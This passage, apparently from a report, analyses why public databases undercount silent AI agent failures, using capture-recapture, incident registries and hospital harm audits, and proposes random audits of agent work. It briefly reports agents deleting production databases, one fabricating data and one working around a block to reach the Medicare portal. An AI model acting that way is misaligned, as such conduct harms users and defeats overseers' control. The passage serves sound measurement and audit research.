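Which incidents get recorded depends on a small number of people. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of the contributors who described their methods simply submitted articles they had come across, so their reading habits strongly affect what the database contains.

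The biases at these stages multiply. The invented figures below show how this could work for failures that fit a database's scope. Each percentage applies only to failures that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Loud failures | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the failure | 100% | 10% |
| Someone attributes it to an agent | 80% | 25% |
| A record survives | 50% | 50% |
| Someone discloses it | 25% | 8% |
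| A database captures it | 50% | 50% |
| **Chance of passing every stage** | **5%** | **0.05%** |

In this example, a loud failure is 100 times as likely as a silent one to become public, although it is at most ten times as likely to get through any single stage.

### Two worlds with nearly the same record

The number of public cases depends on how many failures of each kind occur and how likely each kind is to become public:

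public cases = L × p + S × q

Here L is the number of loud failures and p is the chance that one is published, while S and q are the same quantities for silent failures. The table compares a world with 100 silent failures to one with 10,000. Both have 1,000 loud failures, and p is 5% and q is 0.05%, as in the invented example above.

| | Few silent failures | Many silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Loud failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
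| Silent failures | 100 | 10,000 |
| Public cases of loud failures | 50 | 50 |
| Public cases of silent failures | 0.05 | 5 |
| All public cases | About 50 | 55 |
| True share of failures that are silent | 9% | 91% |
| Silent share of the public cases | 0.1% | 9% |

The second world has 100 times as many silent failures, but only about five more public cases. A count of 50 would often vary by more than that by chance. Silent failures make up 9% of the second world's public cases, the same as their true share of all failures in the first. Someone who judged by the public cases would conclude that silent failures were rare in the second world, even though they were ten times as common as loud ones.

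Counting the public silent cases separately isn't enough to estimate how many silent failures there were. Suppose five are public. If a silent failure has a 0.05% chance of becoming public, there were about 10,000 silent failures, but if the chance is 5%, there were about 100. To work out the chance, we would need to know how many silent failures never became public, which is what we are trying to estimate.

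Researchers can at least calculate how wrong the record might be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski, which considers every possibility for the missing cases. Suppose the record contains a tenth of all failures, and 9% of the recorded failures are silent. The true silent share would be 0.9% if all the unpublished failures were loud and 90.9% if they were all silent. This range narrows only as more failures become public.

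Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots shows how many failures public records can miss. They estimated that in 2025, chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with US users. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year. Some entries covered many conversations, but the gap is still very large.

The rise in matching database entries, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, was also a misleading measure of how dangerous chatbots had become. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to about 33%. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, and they don't concern agents.

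### Estimating the missing cases from two databases

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, might seem to offer a way around this. Suppose a biologist catches 20 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. She later catches 16 fish, and 6 of them have marks. Since 37.5% of the second catch is marked, the 20 marked fish are probably about 37.5% of all the fish in the pond. The formula is

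N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of fish in both, and N is the estimated total. In this example, N is 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53.

Wang and colleagues compared two public collections of AI incidents, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with 6 in both, which makes 30 different incidents. They didn't estimate a total, but the capture-recapture formula used to count fish gives about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6), so about 23 would be missing from both collections. With only six matches, the estimate is very uncertain, and a rough 95% range would run from 30 to about 70.

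The method assumes that the set of incidents stays the same while researchers compile the lists, that they can recognize the same incident in both, and that every incident is equally likely to be listed. It also assumes that being in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. That is doubtful here, because both databases rely heavily on news reports. Many journalists covered the SaaStr deletion, so it was likely to enter both, while an incident that no journalist covered could easily be in neither. This shared reliance on news increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

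Matching on titles can have the opposite effect. One database might call an incident "Coding agent deletes shop's orders" and the other "AI tool wipes retailer's database". Only the first title contains "agent", so a search for that word would miss the match. Suppose four of the 20 AIAAIC incidents were also in the AI Incident Database under titles without "agent". That database's list would grow to 20 and the overlap to 10, and the estimate would fall to 40.

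How researchers build their lists can matter even more. For their main study, Wang and colleagues gathered 979 candidate records from the two databases and found only 29 duplicates. With those numbers, the same formula would give a total of more than 7,000, nearly twice the 3,754 records in both databases together. The candidates were a different and much broader set of incidents, and many turned out not to be agent failures. Part of the low overlap may come from the search, which used product names taken from AIAAIC's records.

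Even with perfect lists, capture-recapture could only estimate the number of incidents that had some chance of getting into a database. It would leave out failures that nobody ever discovers, such as a job application that an agent wrongly dropped, just as it leaves out fish that live under a rock and never swim into a net.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a collection devoted to agents, has the same limitation. It presents 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, then had a second person check every record. They warn that duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

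In 184 of the 487 records (38%), the event harmed a real person or organization. This percentage mostly reflects which kinds of event the registry contains, so it is a poor measure of risk.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| An agent failed without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone reported a weakness so that it could be fixed | 199 | 2 |
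| Researchers demonstrated a problem | 86 | 3 |

If Kumar and colleagues had found another 200 reported weaknesses, two of them with real harm, the overall share of records involving real harm would have dropped from 38% to 27% without any agent becoming safer. A single prolific source can also lower the share. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but excluding the records from one security research website raises that to 31%.

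Of the failures without an attacker, which include the kinds of accident most relevant here, 95% caused real harm. Harmless mistakes are mostly missing from the public cases, because people usually have no reason to publish anything when an agent nearly deletes a database. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show how often agents' mistakes cause harm.

Kumar and colleagues warn against using any of their counts to estimate how often agents fail or how risky they are to use. The warning is more credible because their employer sells security products for agents, which gave them a commercial reason to present the figures as measures of risk.

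The same caution applies to other collections. Wang and colleagues found an undetected error in 152 of their 695 incidents (22%), while Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent. Differences in definition and selection could explain the entire gap. Other kinds of data don't show how often failures go unnoticed either. Reddit posts bore almost no relation to what experienced users had encountered, and the 79% figure from ChatGPT conversations includes people who noticed a problem but didn't mention it.

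Wu argues that incident reports should state how long the failure went unnoticed and who finally noticed it. None of the fields that Kumar and colleagues describe contains the detection delay. If reports included it, researchers could compare delays among known failures, but they still couldn't tell how many failures remained unknown.

### What the cases do establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. Railway confirmed that an agent's command deleted PocketOS's database, and OpenAI confirmed that its agent got into the Medicare portal. These cases show that agents can delete production databases and that such intrusions can go unnoticed at the time.

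Public cases also provide a lower bound on the number of failures, once researchers remove duplicates and cases wrongly blamed on an agent, as the missing season of *The Challenge Sverige* may have been. That bound can be extremely low, as the 12 database entries about chatbots and self-harm show.

The cases are most useful for explaining how failures arise. At PocketOS, the agent found a token with more power than its owner realized and sent a deletion command that took effect immediately. Railway could extend its 48-hour delay to such commands without knowing how often this happened, but a company deciding whether to spend $200,000 on preventing similar deletions would need to know how often they happen, which can't be determined from one case.

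Public cases of silent failures are useful in the same way, but they probably aren't typical. Wang and colleagues describe an A$440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte produced for an Australian government department with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. If Deloitte had written the report for a private client, no outside academic would have had the chance to read it.

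### Can loud failures reveal silent ones?

Loud and silent failures may have the same causes, such as an agent acting on a guess without checking it, as happened at PocketOS. If so, a loud failure is evidence that silent ones exist.

Wu's incidents provide some support for this. He separates the event that starts a failure from whatever spreads it and whatever hides it. In one case, an automated tool added new code to eight scripts but left out a line the code needed. Python normally stops with an error when this happens, which would have made the failure much easier to notice. But each script had a safeguard that caught the error and carried on without the new code, so everything appeared to work.

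This makes it reasonable to expect silent failures wherever a loud one came from an unchecked guess, but we can't infer how many. Suppose the furniture shop has ten folders, and its staff use only two of them every day. If the agent's mistaken deletions were spread evenly, there would be four in the rarely used folders for every one in the busy folders. But the spread could depend on the agent's task. An agent working mainly on current orders would make more of its mistakes in the busy folders, while one clearing out old files would make most of them in the others.

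Some silent failures may also be unlike any that users notice at once. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was working around a block to answer a question about spending. We could learn very little about how often agents work around blocks from a thousand reports of deleted databases.

A second argument is that people find silent failures when they investigate loud ones. The Hugging Face attack led to the reviews that uncovered Anthropic's three incidents and the Medicare intrusion, and news of the PocketOS deletion led a developer to discover two months of unneeded log entries. Lemkin had noticed the SaaStr agent's fabricated data before the deletion, so that case doesn't support this argument.

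These reviews show that silent failures existed, at least in the places reviewed. But a company that looks and finds nothing has little reason to announce it, so we can't tell what proportion of reviews find silent failures. Anthropic's review is more informative than most because the company published the number of runs it checked (141,006) as well as the number with incidents (six).

A review also tends to find the kind of failure the reviewers are looking for. Anthropic was searching for agents that had reached real organizations, and would probably not have noticed one that had copied a wrong figure into a report. Wu's own checks had mostly failed because nobody had thought to look for those kinds of problem. He later damaged his system deliberately in 16 ways, ten that repeated known incidents and six that tested weaknesses he suspected. The system eventually detected all 16, but only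 after he had added new checks in response to those six. That result can't show how the system would handle a failure he hadn't imagined.

Wu counted at least 28 silent failures across his 22 incidents, and he kept finding them at a roughly constant rate even as he fixed the known ones and added defenses. He may have been getting better at finding them, or his changes to the system may have been creating new ones.

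### How hospitals measured what they were missing

A better way to find failures missing from public cases is to choose cases before anyone knows whether something went wrong. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this for patients on Medicare, a federal health insurance program.

HHS OIG took a random sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers searched their medical records in two stages for harm from any cause. They didn't start from incident reports, so they could also find harm that hospitals hadn't reported. They found 299 harm events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

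HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their systems had captured these events. In 2023, 154 hospitals returned surveys covering 266 of the events. The hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the other 16%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* adds that hospitals investigated few of the events they had captured, and even fewer led to improvements.

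Hospitals disclosed even fewer events than they captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 captured events to state or federal authorities, and had reported five. Someone relying on those reports would have seen only five of the 266 events in the surveys.

An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that incident reporting captured 14% of harm events. The newer study's 35% also includes events captured by hospitals' other monitoring systems, so the increase doesn't show that staff got better at reporting.

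Staff can notice harm without reporting it. For 46% of the missed events, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm, and for 18%, recording it wasn't standard practice at the hospital. In some of these cases, a nurse may well have seen what happened. The studies therefore measure how much harm was missing from the hospitals' systems, not how much went unnoticed. Researchers studying agents would have to ask separately whether people had noticed each failure.

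### A random audit of agent work

Wang and colleagues used a small version of this approach to check their own search. They took a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 agent incidents (8.2%). At that rate, they would have missed roughly 230 incidents across all 2,775 such records. They could estimate the total because they had a complete list of records to sample from.

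A company could do the same with its agents' work by choosing tasks at random from a list of everything the agents had attempted, including tasks that seemed to go well. It would ask the users whether anything had gone wrong before telling them about any mistakes, because someone who has just heard about a mistake may believe they had already noticed it.

Reviewers who hadn't seen the users' answers would then compare each user's instructions with the agent's commands and the state of the files, accounts and databases afterward. The commands alone don't show whether the agent deleted the right rows. To save time, the reviewers could screen all the sampled tasks quickly and examine the suspicious ones in detail. They should also examine some of the others this way, to find out what the screening missed.

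Hospitals missed many events because they defined harm too narrowly, so the reviewers would need written rules about what counts as a failure. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events Toolkit* describes the office's review process and has a companion guide to identifying harm. An agent audit would need a similar guide, with severity ratings based on what the agent destroyed, spent or exposed. The raters shouldn't know whether the user noticed the failure, because they might rate hidden failures as worse.

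Reviewers make mistakes too, so the company could plant known errors in copies of the sampled tasks to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If they found 80 of 100 planted errors, they probably missed some real ones too. But 80% would be only a rough guide to the share of real errors they found, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find.

Finding rare failures requires a large sample. If a severe failure occurs once in 1,000 tasks, a review of 1,000 tasks has about a 37% chance of finding none. The company could review a larger share of the tasks in which an agent was able to delete things, spend money or share files. Suppose it has 5,000 of those tasks and 95,000 others, and reviews 1,000 from each group. To estimate the total number of failures, it would count each failure found in the first group as about 5 and each one found in the second as about 95. Without this weighting,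 the company would exaggerate how common failures were overall.

Suppose that after a year of such audits, the reviewers have found 20 severe failures and 150 mild ones among the tasks with these powerful permissions. Users already knew about 14 of the severe failures (70%) and 60 of the mild ones (40%). Allowing for chance, the true share of severe failures that users notice would probably be between 48% and 85%. That would be strong evidence against the claim that users almost always notice severe errors, at least for this kind of work in this company. It would also support the weaker claim that they notice severe errors more often than mild ones, if people had checked both kinds of work about equally closely.

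*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* concludes that getting audit data from organizations that use AI is the most direct way to learn how often their systems fail. It also recommends logging near misses, which are errors that someone catches before they take effect. Aviation has a well-established confidential system for reporting safety problems, but Kumar and colleagues note that its voluntary reports can't show how often those problems occur.

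An audit would still have gaps. Companies with careful staff might be more willing to take part, and others might keep embarrassing results private. The reviewers could check a company's own database, but often couldn't see what happened to an outsider who received an agent's email. They could still find an intrusion like the one at the Medicare portal by reading the agent's commands, even if neither the user nor the victim had noticed it.
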